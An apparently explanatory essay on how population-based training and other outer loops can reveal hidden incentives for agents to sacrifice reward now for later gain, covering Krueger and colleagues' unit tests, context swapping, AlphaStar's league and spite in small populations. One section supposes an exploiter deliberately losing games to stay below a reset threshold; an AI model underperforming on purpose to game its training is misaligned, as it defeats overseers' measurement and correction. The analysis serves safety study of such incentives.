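An outer loop can favour agents that give up reward now for more later, even while the inner loop trains them to do the opposite. Krueger and colleagues showed this in 2020 in a population-based training (PBT) experiment simple enough to check by hand. The AlphaStar league of October 2019 probably did not have this effect, because every game of StarCraft starts afresh and no rule copied a successful learner's weights over another's.

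The experiment tests whether a training process reveals a hidden incentive. An agent has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would improve its performance. The incentive is revealed if the training process would teach the behaviour more often than chance, given enough training and a capable enough network. Otherwise it is hidden. A revealed incentive may still have no visible effect, for instance because the behaviour is too hard to learn. So in a complicated game, it would be hard to tell whether an agent ignores later episodes or just hasn't found a way to profit from them. Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests", very simple environments where an agent should easily learn anything its training favours.

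### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

In the main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In the ordinary version of this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the test, the agent's reward depends on its current move and on the move it made one step earlier:

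| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that cooperates with probability q therefore earns (q − 1)/2 per step on average, which ranges from −1/2 if it always defects to 0 if it always cooperates. More cooperation always gives a higher average reward in the long run.

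The agent observes nothing, not even its own last move. Its policy is a single number, θ, which a standard formula converts into the probability p of defecting. The inner loop trains θ by REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so a move gets credit only for the reward at the same step. In effect, each step is an episode, and cooperating sacrifices reward in one episode for more in the next.

On average, one update changes θ by

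η · p(1 − p) / 2

where η is the learning rate. This is always positive, so the inner loop always pushes the agent towards defecting. The push is weakest when the agent almost always makes the same move, because it then rarely tries the alternative. If only this average push mattered, an agent that began by cooperating 90% of the time would fall to 50% after about 27 updates at the highest starting learning rate in the experiment (1.0), and after about 2,700 at the lowest (0.01).

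Without an outer loop, the agents almost always learned to defect. They passed the test, since the aim was a myopic agent.

### Adding population-based training

Krueger and colleagues then added PBT as an outer loop around the same learners, without changing their rewards. PBT used the top-20% rule, with the reward on each interval's final step as fitness. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, and did so nearly all the time in the most extreme settings.

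The researchers compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and found more cooperation in the larger ones. They had expected this because a larger population is more likely to contain an exceptional agent for the outer loop to copy. Each agent's starting θ comes from a standard normal distribution, so about 1.4% of agents begin with at least a 90% chance of cooperating. The chance of having at least one such agent is 13% in a population of 10 and 76% in a population of 100. A population of 1,000 has about 14 of them.

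Shorter intervals also increased cooperation. Krueger and colleagues expected this because shorter intervals let the outer loop act more often. The result is surprising if outer loops favor later rewards because they wait longer between decisions. In hyperparameter tuning, short intervals were thought to make selection short-sighted, and Dalibard and Jaderberg blamed greedy selection for poor learning-rate schedules.

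Two features of the design probably strengthen the effect. First, fitness is the reward on a single step, which depends on only two moves, so the outer loop measures no more behaviour with an interval of 100 steps than with one of 10, but the inner loop gets ten times as many updates to train cooperation away before the next copy step. Second, PBT also copies learning rates, and cooperators with low learning rates keep cooperating longest. Selection may therefore have preserved cooperation partly by favouring agents that learned slowly.

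### Five agents and an interval of one step

Cooperation appeared even when PBT copied agents after every step. A longer time scale can't explain this, because both loops then use the reward from one step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also responds to a correlation between an agent's policy and the state it inherits from its own past. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, which adds 1 to its current reward.

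The paper's example has no inner loop and starts with five agents that always cooperate. Agent A1 then switches to defecting. After each step, PBT copies the best agent's policy over the worst agent's. The overwritten agent stays in its own environment, so its next reward still depends on the last move made there.

| Step | A1 | A2 | A3, A4 and A5 | Copy after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | A1 over A2 |
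| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A2 over A1, no change |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A3 over A1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A3 over A1, no change |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A3 over A2 |

Defecting wins one round for A1 and one for A2, each time using up the benefit of an earlier cooperative move. Krueger and colleagues work through the first two steps and conclude that the copying then repeats in a cycle, which would keep defection from taking over. If we continue under the same rule, cooperation does even better, because no defectors remain after step 5.

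The example explains how cooperation can survive but not how it could start. If all five agents defect and one switches to cooperating, it earns −1 and comes last, so PBT immediately overwrites it. With an interval of two steps, the same agent would earn −1 and then 0. Only the second reward would count, and it would beat the defectors' −1/2. In the actual experiment, the starting population contained a mixture of policies, so cooperation did not have to arise among defectors.

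### Separating the two explanations

Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately by looking for one algorithm with only the longer time scale and another with only the correlation. Both algorithms could produce cooperation.

For the longer time scale, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that also used REINFORCE, adjusting the agent's parameters to increase its total reward over the last T steps. The agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1. Cooperating throughout the window loses T/2 in reward and gains T − 1, because the benefit of the final move arrives after the window closes. The net gain is T/2 − 1, which is −1/2 for one step, 0 for two and 4 for ten. An outer loop can therefore reward sacrifices without keeping a population or copying anything, if it sums rewards over enough steps. However, cooperation was less complete than under PBT with short intervals.

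For the correlation, they used Q-learning without any outer loop. Q-learning estimates how good each move is. With a discount factor of 0 and nothing to observe, the estimate is just the average reward the agent has received for that move. The agent made the move with the higher estimate 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random.

If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, these averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would learn to defect. But when an agent mostly repeats its moves, the previous move usually matches the current one. Nearly every cooperative move in a long run of cooperation therefore earns 0, while nearly every defection in a long run of defection earns −1/2.

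In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, at rates of about 80–90% in the runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail. Its value estimates for cooperating and defecting both stayed around −0.07. When the estimate for defecting rose above the one for cooperating, the agent began to defect, received a few rewards of −1/2 and switched back. In the other 20 runs, it settled on defecting. Its rare cooperative moves then almost always followed a defection, so their average reward was about −0.92, well below the −0.45 for defecting.

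The researchers got Q-learning to fail in this way by giving each agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, which lowered its first estimate for defecting to −1/2, and starting it as if it had just cooperated. The cooperation lasted through runs of 50,000 steps as well as the usual 3,000. Without this kind of start, the agents always learned to defect. I'd treat this result as evidence that the correlation can matter, not as an estimate of how often it does.

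### Sacrificing accuracy

Krueger and colleagues built a second unit test, this one for supervised learning. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step.

Raising the second prediction from 0 to just over 0.5 increases its expected squared error from 1 to about 1.25. At the next step, this removes the error due to the first number's variance, so the trick lowers total error whenever that variance is above 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent never favors the trick, because the increase and the reduction in error fall on different steps. The learners trained without an outer loop passed the test, but those trained with PBT and a large population often failed it by using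 the trick.

A third experiment simulates a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network estimates how likely a user is to click each type of article, and the site picks the top article at random, weighted by those probabilities. Seeing an article increases the user's interest in that type. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article. The recommender can therefore improve its accuracy by learning about its users, by narrowing their interests, or by losing the types of user whose clicks it predicts badly.

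The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each. In the PBT version, the outer loop copied weights every ten steps based on accuracy and did not change the hyperparameters. PBT improved accuracy and sped up learning, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site.

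Faster learning alone could produce faster change, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at the same accuracy. PBT was associated with more change than ordinary training above about 60% accuracy, and with less below that. They infer that only fairly good predictors can exploit the incentive. The pattern held under other simulation settings if the site began with a roughly even mix of users and that mix could change faster than the users' interests.

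This is weaker evidence than the prisoner's dilemma. The simulation has no separate measure of sacrifice, and an article that changes users' habits may also be the most accurate recommendation at the time. PBT would also copy a network whose users had become predictable, whether or not its weights had caused this. The experiment does show that adding an outer loop can increase an unintended side effect, with the performance measure unchanged.

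### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between environments so that one learner's sacrifice benefits another. There are as many copies of the environment as learners. With N of each, Krueger and colleagues place learner i at step t in environment

j = (i + t) mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. Each learner moves one environment along at every step, and at the end of the row it returns to the beginning. If N is larger than the interval, no learner visits the same environment twice before the next copy step.

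Suppose the five cooperators rotate in this way and A1 again switches to defecting. A1 now moves into an environment where a cooperator has just been, so it earns +1/2 again instead of −1/2. The agent that moves into A1's old environment earns −1 for cooperating there and comes last, so PBT overwrites it with a defector. Defection died out without rotation, but with rotation and the same copying rule, all five agents are defecting after four to seven steps, depending on how PBT breaks ties.

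Context swapping brought both cooperation and distorted predictions close to their levels without an outer loop. It also worked when REINFORCE was the outer loop, and it kept Q-learning agents from ever cooperating more than half the time. The main exception was with ten learners and an interval of one step, where the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Chance may explain some of this, because frequent copying in a small population can spread a trait that has no advantage.

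In the news simulation, context swapping had no clear effect on how much users changed under PBT, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. The method assumes that the environments are interchangeable. The 20 simulated sites began with the same users but soon had different audiences, so what a network learned on one site could be wrong for the next. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't suit this kind of problem. This limitation is serious because a recommender has the most to gain from changing users when its service keeps the same users over time.

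### What the effect requires

The experiments point to three conditions for PBT to reward a sacrifice across episodes:

- Something that the sacrifice changes must persist into later episodes.
- The tendency to make the sacrifice must pass to copies and survive their further training.
- Enough of the benefit must return to the lineage that paid the cost.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the previous move persists into the next step. If the environment chose that move at random at every step, cooperating would reduce the reward by 1/2 and bring no benefit. Copies inherit the tendency to cooperate through θ, and longer intervals reduce cooperation at least partly because the inner loop has more time to erase that tendency. Context swapping only redirects the benefit, while the previous move still persists and θ is still copied. This change is usually enough to make cooperation disappear.

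In a related DeepMind experiment, Wang, Hughes and colleagues had to arrange for the benefit of a sacrifice to return. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018) used PBT on 50 agents that played in groups of five. In one game, agents earn reward by collecting apples, but the apples stop growing unless someone leaves the field to clean up a polluted water supply, which earns nothing. The outer loop evolved a small network that gave each agent an extra internal reward based on how well it and the other players were doing. Fitness counted only the apples and penalties in the game.

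Evolutionary theory predicts that altruism will not evolve this way if the groups form at random, because agents that never clean get the same apples without doing the work. Wang and colleagues therefore tried grouping cooperative agents together. In another version, all five players shared one internal reward network, and the outer loop scored it on the group's total reward. They report that selection structured in these ways produced cooperation. The sacrifices in these games benefit the whole group within the same episode, so the experiment doesn't test foresight across episodes, but it supports the idea that copying alone is not enough.

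The unit tests also make every other condition favorable to sacrifice. The benefit is twice as large as the sacrifice and arrives after one step, cooperation depends on a single number, and the starting population already contains cooperators. In a large game, a sacrifice would first have to arise in a network with millions of weights, then survive any copy decisions made before its benefit arrived.

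### Could it happen in AlphaStar's league?

Each game of StarCraft begins with new bases and nothing on the map from the previous game, so an agent can't store resources for its next game or weaken its next opponent's starting position. The only important things that carry over are the learners' weights, the pool of frozen opponents, and the win-rate estimates used to match opponents.

The clearest way for a learner to benefit from losing is to lower its estimated win rates. In the earlier example of prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), a learner beats four past players in 100%, 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With the default weighting and p at 2, it wins about 29% of its games against them. If it lost to the easiest player on purpose until its estimated win rate against that player fell to 20%, PFSP would give that player 42% of the games. If the learner then went back to playing properly,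 it would win 59% of its games until the estimate caught up.

Every deliberate loss has a return of −1, so the inner loop trains against it. Selection could favour losing now to win later only if the outer loop rewarded the later wins. The October league doesn't reward them, because no learner's weights replace another's, however often it wins. Something does persist between games, but the league has no way to spread the habit of exploiting it.

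A learner is also unlikely to gain much later by influencing the opponent pool. If it played badly when the league saved a snapshot, it would only add an easy opponent, which PFSP would rarely choose. It could also hide a strong strategy so that the exploiters never learned to stop it, but then it would win less now, and any weakness this left in the exploiters would also help the other main agents.

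The learner's weights also link one game to later ones, and a main agent keeps its weights for 44 days. An agent that practises an unfamiliar unit may lose some games but become stronger later. If an agent happens to practise in a useful way, it keeps the benefit, but the league doesn't make more agents like it. The gradient updates discourage any practice that reduces the agent's chance of winning the current game.

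Other systems come closer to meeting all three conditions.

| System | What persists between episodes | Does success lead to copying? | Who gets the later benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma test | The previous move | Yes | Usually the same lineage |
| The same test with context swapping | The previous move | Yes | Another learner |
| Capture the Flag | Weights and ratings | Yes | Often the whole population |
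| January league | Weights and frozen opponents | Probably | Unknown |
| October league | Weights, frozen opponents and win-rate estimates | No | The learner itself or the whole league |

The Capture the Flag system copies successful agents, but each agent's partners and opponents come from the same population of 30. If an agent taught its opponents a bad habit, the other agents could exploit it too. An agent whose sacrifices improved its own later play would keep more of the benefit, and population-based training (PBT) could spread the trait if the improvement came before a copy of another agent replaced that agent.

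The small StarCraft league of Han and colleagues links games differently. Its exploiters can resume from an earlier snapshot that wins 20–50% of its games against the current main agent. Snapshots therefore remain available for longer if the main agent is slow to learn to beat them. This could favour exploiters whose strategies are hard to learn to beat, perhaps even if they win fewer games. Nobody has tested whether it does, and the inner loop still trains those exploiters to win each game.

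### Other remedies and their costs

A simple alternative to context swapping is to measure fitness in a fresh environment. Before each copy decision, every agent would play test episodes from a standard starting point. In the prisoner's dilemma, the test could be a single move after a randomly chosen previous one. Defecting would then score 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so the outer loop would reward defecting, as the inner loop does. If the test instead totaled the score over ten connected moves, cooperating would again score higher. The test episodes therefore have to be as short as the training episodes and independent of each other.

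Testing agents in fresh environments takes extra computing time. Agents in Capture the Flag played at least 1,000 games between changes to their settings, and another 1,000 games for testing would double the total. Testing on 100 games would add 10%, but the estimated win rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so luck would decide many close comparisons. In a league, the test opponents should also come from outside the agent's training, or the agent could still benefit from having influenced them.

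This remedy can't remove advantages stored in the agent's weights. An agent that sacrificed early games to learn something useful would still do well in a fresh test. Designers would often want to keep that kind of learning, but because of it, a fresh test doesn't guarantee myopic selection.

The outer loop could instead copy hyperparameters and leave each agent's weights alone. A cooperator's θ would then never spread directly, but neither would one agent's lucky discoveries, which, as Jaderberg and colleagues note, benefit the whole population in ordinary PBT. The outer loop would also still have some influence on behaviour, because favouring low learning rates can help existing habits survive.

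Resetting the agent, as Vinyals and colleagues did, prevents inheritance more completely, but it erases the agent's skill along with any habit it has picked up. In smaller projects, the agent may not regain enough skill, as Han and colleagues found when their exploiters fell behind the main agent. Resetting the environment avoids that loss, but a real news service can't restore its users' old interests.

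Lengthening the interval is a less reliable fix. It reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but fitness there was based only on the final step. If fitness were the total reward over the interval, a longer interval would also bring more delayed benefits into the comparison, as it did with the REINFORCE outer loop.

### No test in a full league

No published replication up to late 2026 tests a full league of main agents, exploiters and frozen opponents. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an earlier workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, reported a simple environment and a remedy, but it belongs to the same project. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has written code to replicate parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment, which also tests the small environment.

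A direct test would need a game designed so that one match affects the next. For example, a fighting game could let a player give up health in one match for an advantage in the next. Researchers could then train three otherwise identical leagues: one that never copied learners, one that copied the most successful, and one that copied them but gave each advantage to a randomly chosen learner. If the sacrifice became common only in the second league, selection among lineages would be the likely cause.

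*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by one of the paper's authors, proposes applying the prisoner's dilemma test to language models by fine-tuning a model on the game with myopic reinforcement learning and checking whether it still cooperates. It reports no results. The original test evaluates a learning algorithm, whereas a pretrained model may cooperate because it is imitating people in its training data. The model may also have read the paper and recognise the test.

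## What changes when agents are scored against other copies?

Agents that learn by playing one another can be scored against each other in two ways. The first is the result of the game, which in StarCraft is zero-sum, so an agent gains only what its opponent loses. The second is a rank among the other agents, which population-based training (PBT) uses to decide which agents to copy and which to overwrite. PBT ranks agents even when each plays its game alone. AlphaStar's exploiters have a zero-sum reward but are not ranked in this way.

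A zero-sum reward favours beating the opponent in the current game, but a rank also depends on games the agent doesn't play. If its rivals do badly in those games, the agent can move up without improving. Selection by rank can therefore favour agents that make their rivals score worse, if they have a way to do so.

### What an exploiter's reward leaves out

Vinyals and colleagues wanted exploiters to help the main agents fix their weaknesses, but the exploiters' reward doesn't depend on whether the main agents improve. A main exploiter gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

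Suppose two exploiters each win 75% of their games against the main agents. One uses an early attack that the main agents can learn to stop within a day, and they scout better from then on. The other relies on an obscure flaw that the main agents never fix. The early attack is far more useful to the league, but both exploiters have an average return of 0.5, so the reward does not favor it.

Timing is another reason exploiters aren't rewarded for teaching the main agents. Each learner trains on its own games, and the main agents first practise against an exploiter's strategy when a frozen copy of the exploiter joins the league. By then, the main exploiter has gone back to its supervised weights. A league exploiter usually keeps its weights after a snapshot, so it may later meet versions of the main agents that have learned to stop its attack, and the better they have learned, the less it wins.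 The gradient from its earlier games doesn't reflect those later losses either, because the return stops at the end of each game.

Exploiters still made the main agents much stronger in DeepMind's tests. This benefit comes from the designers' choice of whom the exploiters play and which agents later practise against their copies. No selection favours exploiters for improving the main agents. Designers could add such selection, for instance by copying the exploiters whose snapshots preceded the main agents' largest gains against outside opponents. They would then have to separate each exploiter's contribution from those of the other eight, which train at the same time.

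### Could an exploiter gain by hiding a winning strategy?

The league resets a main exploiter's weights once it wins over 70% of its games against each main agent, instead of letting it run for the full 22 hours. Suppose that after six hours an exploiter has found an attack that would win 80% of its games. If it always uses the attack, its average return is 0.6, but it is soon reset. A freshly reset exploiter wins fewer than 20% of its games at first, for an average return below −0.6. If the exploiter instead deliberately lost enough games to stay at 69%, its average return would be 0.38, and it would keep its weights for another 16 hours. Over the full 22 hours, holding back could easily earn more reward.

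The game reward gives an exploiter no gradient towards holding back to delay its snapshot, because the reward from the extra hours comes in other episodes. Ordinary training therefore pushes its win rate past the 70% threshold. No copying step favours holding back either, and the time limit eventually resets an exploiter that does it. Main agents can't delay their snapshots, because the league takes them on a fixed schedule.

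This could change if the league regularly replaced the exploiters that won least often against the main agents with copies of those that won most often. The main agents would gradually learn to beat strategies that had joined the league, but they would get no practice against a strategy that never joined, so it would keep working. An exploiter that threw games to stay just below the threshold for joining could then outrank its rivals and spread, as long as the inner loop's training didn't eliminate the habit of throwing games.

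### Why harming rivals pays in small populations

Biologists studied selection among a limited number of rivals long before PBT. Their central concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy. Once a whole population uses such a strategy, no rare alternative can spread. The original definition assumes an infinite population. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended it to finite populations and found that stable behaviour there is "spiteful", meaning that a player acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own. This tendency is stronger in smaller populations.

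The effect arises because a player never meets itself. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, writes out the payoffs for N players who each play all the others. Suppose one mutant uses strategy A and everyone else uses X, and let w(A | X) be the payoff of A against X. The average payoffs are

Mutant: w(A | X)

Every other player: [(N − 2) · w(X | X) + w(X | A)] / (N − 1)

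The mutant spreads if its average is higher. It can achieve this by earning more itself or by reducing w(X | A), the amount that others earn against it. As Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, explain, selection in a finite population is equivalent to maximising relative payoff:

relative payoff = own payoff − average payoff of the other N − 1 players

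Suppose an act lowers an agent's own score by 1 point and one rival's by 8. In a population of N agents, the others' average score falls by 8/(N − 1), so the agent's score relative to that average changes by −1 + 8/(N − 1). The act therefore raises the agent's relative score only in populations of fewer than nine.

Gu and colleagues study a milder form of the same effect, in contests where players spend effort to win a prize. In the simplest version, each player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. With N players, the effort level that is stable under selection is N/(N − 1) times the Nash equilibrium level, because extra effort also reduces everyone else's chance of winning. The table shows both effects for a prize of 100 points.

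| Population | Change in relative payoff from the harmful act | Nash effort per player | Effort per player under selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +7 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | +1 | 16 | 20 |
| 9 | 0 | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| 30 | −0.72 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | −0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In every row, the players' combined effort under selection equals the whole prize, so on average they gain nothing by competing. The harmful act leaves a population even worse off. Suppose each agent that uses it picks a victim at random. In a population of five, agents that use it score 1 point more than those that don't, however many already do. Once all five use it, each scores −9, losing 1 point by using it and 8 more from the others' use of it, and none has gained on its rivals.

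Selection by rank can also discourage help that would benefit the helper. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (Chalub and Souza, 2025) discusses a game in which each player may put one unit into a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor r and divided equally among all players. With four players and r = 6, each unit contributed returns 1.5 to every player, so the contributor gains 0.5 after subtracting the unit it put in. But each of the other three gains 1.5 from that unit. A player who withholds its unit therefore gives up 0.5 but improves its score relative to each of the others by 1.

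Chalub and Souza call a strategy "insuperable" if no opponent can score more than the player who uses it, and argue that small populations tend to evolve towards such strategies. They illustrate aggression with the hawk–dove game, in which two players compete for something worth 3 points. Two hawks fight and lose 10 points between them, so each averages −3.5 after counting the prize. A hawk takes all 3 points from a dove, and two doves average 1.5 each. A hawk therefore never scores less than its opponent, even though hawks do badly against one another. In their simulations, a single hawk was more likely than chance to take over a population of up to 13, and less likely than chance to take over a larger one.

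A large population protects against harmful behavior only when that behavior also lowers the score of the agent doing the harm. In one of Neill's examples, a mutant and an ordinary player score the same against ordinary players, but an ordinary player scores nothing against a mutant. With 50 players, a lone mutant averages 2 points and the others average 1.96. The lone mutant keeps a small advantage however large the population is, but the advantage disappears once there are three mutants.

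Patel, West and Biernaskie, in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, classify such indiscriminate harm as selfish rather than spiteful. When places in the next generation are limited, removing one competitor leaves more room for everyone else, including the individual that caused the harm. They show that true spite, which lowers the actor's own reproductive success, evolves only if individuals direct it at those less related to them. This difference in classification doesn't change the predictions. In PBT, selection could favour harm because the agent that causes it gains more copies. True spite would require agents to recognise copies of themselves, perhaps by their style of play, and spare them.

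A population may also have no stable strategy. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) shows that a finite symmetric two-player game has no such strategy exactly when its relative payoffs form a generalised rock-paper-scissors game, in which every strategy loses to some other strategy. Selection by rank would then keep replacing one winner with another, as can happen in self-play.

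### When rivals can affect one another's fitness

Schaffer's result matters for PBT only if one agent's behaviour can change another agent's fitness. In the Atari experiments of Jaderberg and colleagues, copying depended on rank, but no network could lower a rival's score, so a network could move up only by playing better.

In the prisoner's dilemma test of Krueger and colleagues, separate environments also keep the benefit of an agent's cooperation from going to its rivals. Context swapping passes that benefit to a rival, so cooperating lowers an agent's rank both by reducing its own reward and by raising the rival's.

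In Jaderberg and colleagues' Capture the Flag experiments, agents could affect one another's ratings, but every win for one team was a loss for the other. If the scores in a population of N agents always add up to zero, an agent's relative payoff is its own payoff multiplied by N/(N − 1), so the two produce the same ranking. An agent can't lower the others' average without raising its own score.

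Sabotaging a teammate doesn't help an agent in this game, because the saboteur shares the defeat and the opponents benefit. An agent could still benefit from damaging a rival's learning, since the rival would lose more games afterwards. If those extra wins went equally to the other 29 agents, the saboteur would get about 3% of them, so the sabotage would be worthwhile only if it did a lot of damage or took little effort.

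| System | Does rank decide copying? | Can agents harm one another's scores? |
|---|---|---|
| PBT on Atari | Yes | No |
| Capture the Flag | Yes | Yes, but others gain what the victim loses |
| Cleanup and Harvest | Yes | Yes, at a small cost |
| AlphaStar's October league | No | Yes, by winning games |

PBT's top-20% copying rule also differs from Schaffer's model because it doesn't depend on an agent's exact lead over the average. Suppose five agents have scores of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the last is about to be overwritten. If it gives up 1 point to lower the score of the agent just above it by 8, their scores become 5 and −1, and the other agent is overwritten instead. Harming a rival is again most likely to help in small populations. In a population of 100, dragging down one rival would move the agent up by only one place, which would rarely save it.

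### Three ways to reward helping

In Cleanup and Harvest, the two games that Wang and colleagues used, agents can both help and harm one another. In Cleanup, someone has to leave the apples to clean the water. In Harvest, apples grow back only where others remain nearby, so the group does best if its members leave some unpicked. In both games, an agent can also tag another, which takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the target.

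The population has 50 agents, so by Schaffer's calculation a tag changes the tagging agent's relative payoff by −1 + 50/49, or about +0.02. Selection on points alone would barely favor a tag that had no other effect. The inner loop would train the agent not to tag, because tagging lowers its own return by one point.

Each five-player game lasts 1,000 steps. An agent's internal reward comes from an evolved "reward network" with two hidden units. The network takes in every player's recent rewards, so an agent can evolve to find other players' success rewarding. A reward loses half its weight in this input after about 27 steps. PBT also copies the policies that choose the agents' actions. Fitness is a running average over roughly the last thousand games.

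Wang and colleagues compared random matchmaking with assortative matchmaking, which groups agents with similar records of cooperation. They measured an agent's cooperation in Cleanup by how long it had spent cleaning in its last game, and in Harvest by how far its return fell below the average.

In the third arrangement, players shared reward networks, which formed a separate population from the policies, and matchmaking was random. For each game, the program drew one network for the whole group. The outer loop scored that network on the group's total return but still copied policies according to each player's own return.

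| Matchmaking | Reward networks | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Total return of 0 | Total return of 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Assortative | None | No better | No better |
| Assortative | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | One per group | Very high | Very high |

In Harvest, a group gets a return of 400 if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The two successful arrangements performed about as well as an earlier internal reward that researchers designed by hand.

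Whether selection favors helping depends on how agents are grouped and scored. Suppose an agent that helps loses 1 point and its four groupmates gain 3 points in total. With random groups, a lone helper in a population of 50 loses 1 point while the other 49 agents gain an average of 0.06, so its relative payoff falls by 1.06. If helpers play only with helpers, each loses 1 point and receives 3, which puts them 2 points ahead of agents in groups where nobody helps. If a shared reward network makes all five players help, the group's total rises by 10 points. The outer loop credits all 10 to that network, so it gets copied.

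Assortative matchmaking didn't work without reward networks, probably because the inner loop undid what selection favoured. Each policy learned from its own apples and penalties, so time spent cleaning lowered its return and the gradient trained it to clean less. An evolved reward network can change this by making a groupmate's success part of the reward the policy learns from. This fits the condition that selection can spread a sacrifice only if it survives further training.

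The evolved reward networks differed between the two games. In Cleanup, a simple preference for seeing others rewarded seemed to be enough. In Harvest, the network's two hidden units evolved large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complicated preference that also discourages others from taking too many apples. Agents in Harvest tagged each other more often when each had its own reward network than when they shared one based on recent rewards. Selection for relative payoff might produce this difference, but the calculated advantage of a tag is so small that other effects of tagging may explain it better.

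Wang and colleagues gave all five players the same network and also scored that network on the group's total return, so their experiment doesn't show which change matters more. Their error bands measure variation among agents in a population, which share ancestors and opponents, so they are a poor guide to how much another run would differ. Still, the difference in Cleanup was between success and complete failure, and random matching with one network per agent failed, as evolutionary theory predicted.

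### Changing partners without selection

Random matchmaking can also help cooperation. In *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, Merrill and McAvoy (2025) studied 50 agents that learned by gradient updates from their own rewards alone. Despite the title, the method isn't PBT, because it never copies or overwrites an agent. In each round, the agents played a repeated game in pairs and updated their strategies, then either kept their partners for the next round or got new ones at random.

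One of the four games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and its partner got 0. An agent's strategy set its probability of cooperating after each combination of moves in the previous turn, so it could respond to its partner during the game, for example by punishing or forgiving a defection.

Fixed pairs almost immediately learned to defect and didn't recover. Agents with random partners also moved towards defection at first, but then learned to cooperate. They earned higher long-run rewards than fixed pairs in all four games. In a version where repeated defection damages the environment, fixed pairs cooperated about two-thirds of the time and averaged just above −1 point, while agents with random partners reached full cooperation. The pattern held when the agents estimated their gradients from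 sampled play instead of calculating them exactly.

Merrill and McAvoy attribute the recovery to forgiving strategies, which often cooperate again after a partner defects. Early on, many agents became extortionate, cooperating just enough to exploit their partners. Two extortionate agents paired together learn to defect, but an extortionate agent paired with a forgiving one can learn to cooperate more. As agents change partners, the forgiving agents' influence spreads through the population.

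The recovery required enough variety among the agents. Populations of fewer than ten usually ended in defection, while larger ones cooperated more reliably and took no longer to do so. However, the most extreme mix of starting strategies did worst, because agents that almost always make the same move have very weak gradients and learn slowly. Neural-network agents were more sensitive to the starting mix than agents that used tables of probabilities, and often failed to cooperate if their starting behaviour was less varied.

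Earlier studies had found that pairing agents with random partners leads to defection. Merrill and McAvoy suggest that those studies may have used too few training episodes, relied on Q-learning, or let agents meet for only one move. The last possibility matters most when comparing Merrill and McAvoy's results with those of Wang and colleagues. In a long repeated game, an agent's cooperation can change how its partner treats it before the game ends, so cooperating can raise its own return. In Cleanup, an agent that leaves to clean benefits four others who can keep picking apples.

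Adding PBT to Merrill and McAvoy's population could prevent cooperation from recovering. After 20,000 rounds of training in one of their runs, extortionate strategies dominated, and the forgiving agents that would later restore cooperation were vulnerable to them. An agent that keeps cooperating with a defector scores 0 while the defector scores 5. A copy step at that point would probably overwrite forgiving agents with copies of the agents exploiting them, and further copying would remove the variety that the recovery depends on.

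## Would the trained agents care about anything beyond the current game?

An agent can behave as if later games mattered without wanting anything from them. The agents in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma test observed nothing and could not plan, yet selection often made them cooperate with their future selves. Krueger and colleagues say a learner "pursues" an incentive whenever it performs the rewarded behaviour, so the agents that cooperated meet that definition.

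Selection over lineages could favour cross-game behaviour without giving agents cross-game aims. An agent aims at a result when it chooses actions because it expects them to bring that result about, so it would act differently if its expectations changed.

### From selection to aims

The argument for expecting such aims is short:

1. The outer loop favours lineages that do well across episodes.
2. Agents that aim at success across episodes do well across episodes.
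3. So the outer loop tends to produce agents with that aim.

Premise 1 is true of some outer loops and false of others. Carlsmith gives a toy example in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the outer loop keeps the agent that does best in the last game. This rule would favour an agent that could sacrifice earlier games to play better in game 100. But winning the first 99 games doesn't count towards selection, so "doing well across episodes" is a poor description of what the rule selects for. Premise 1 is false of AlphaStar's October 2019 league, because the league never replaces one learner with a copy of a more successful one.

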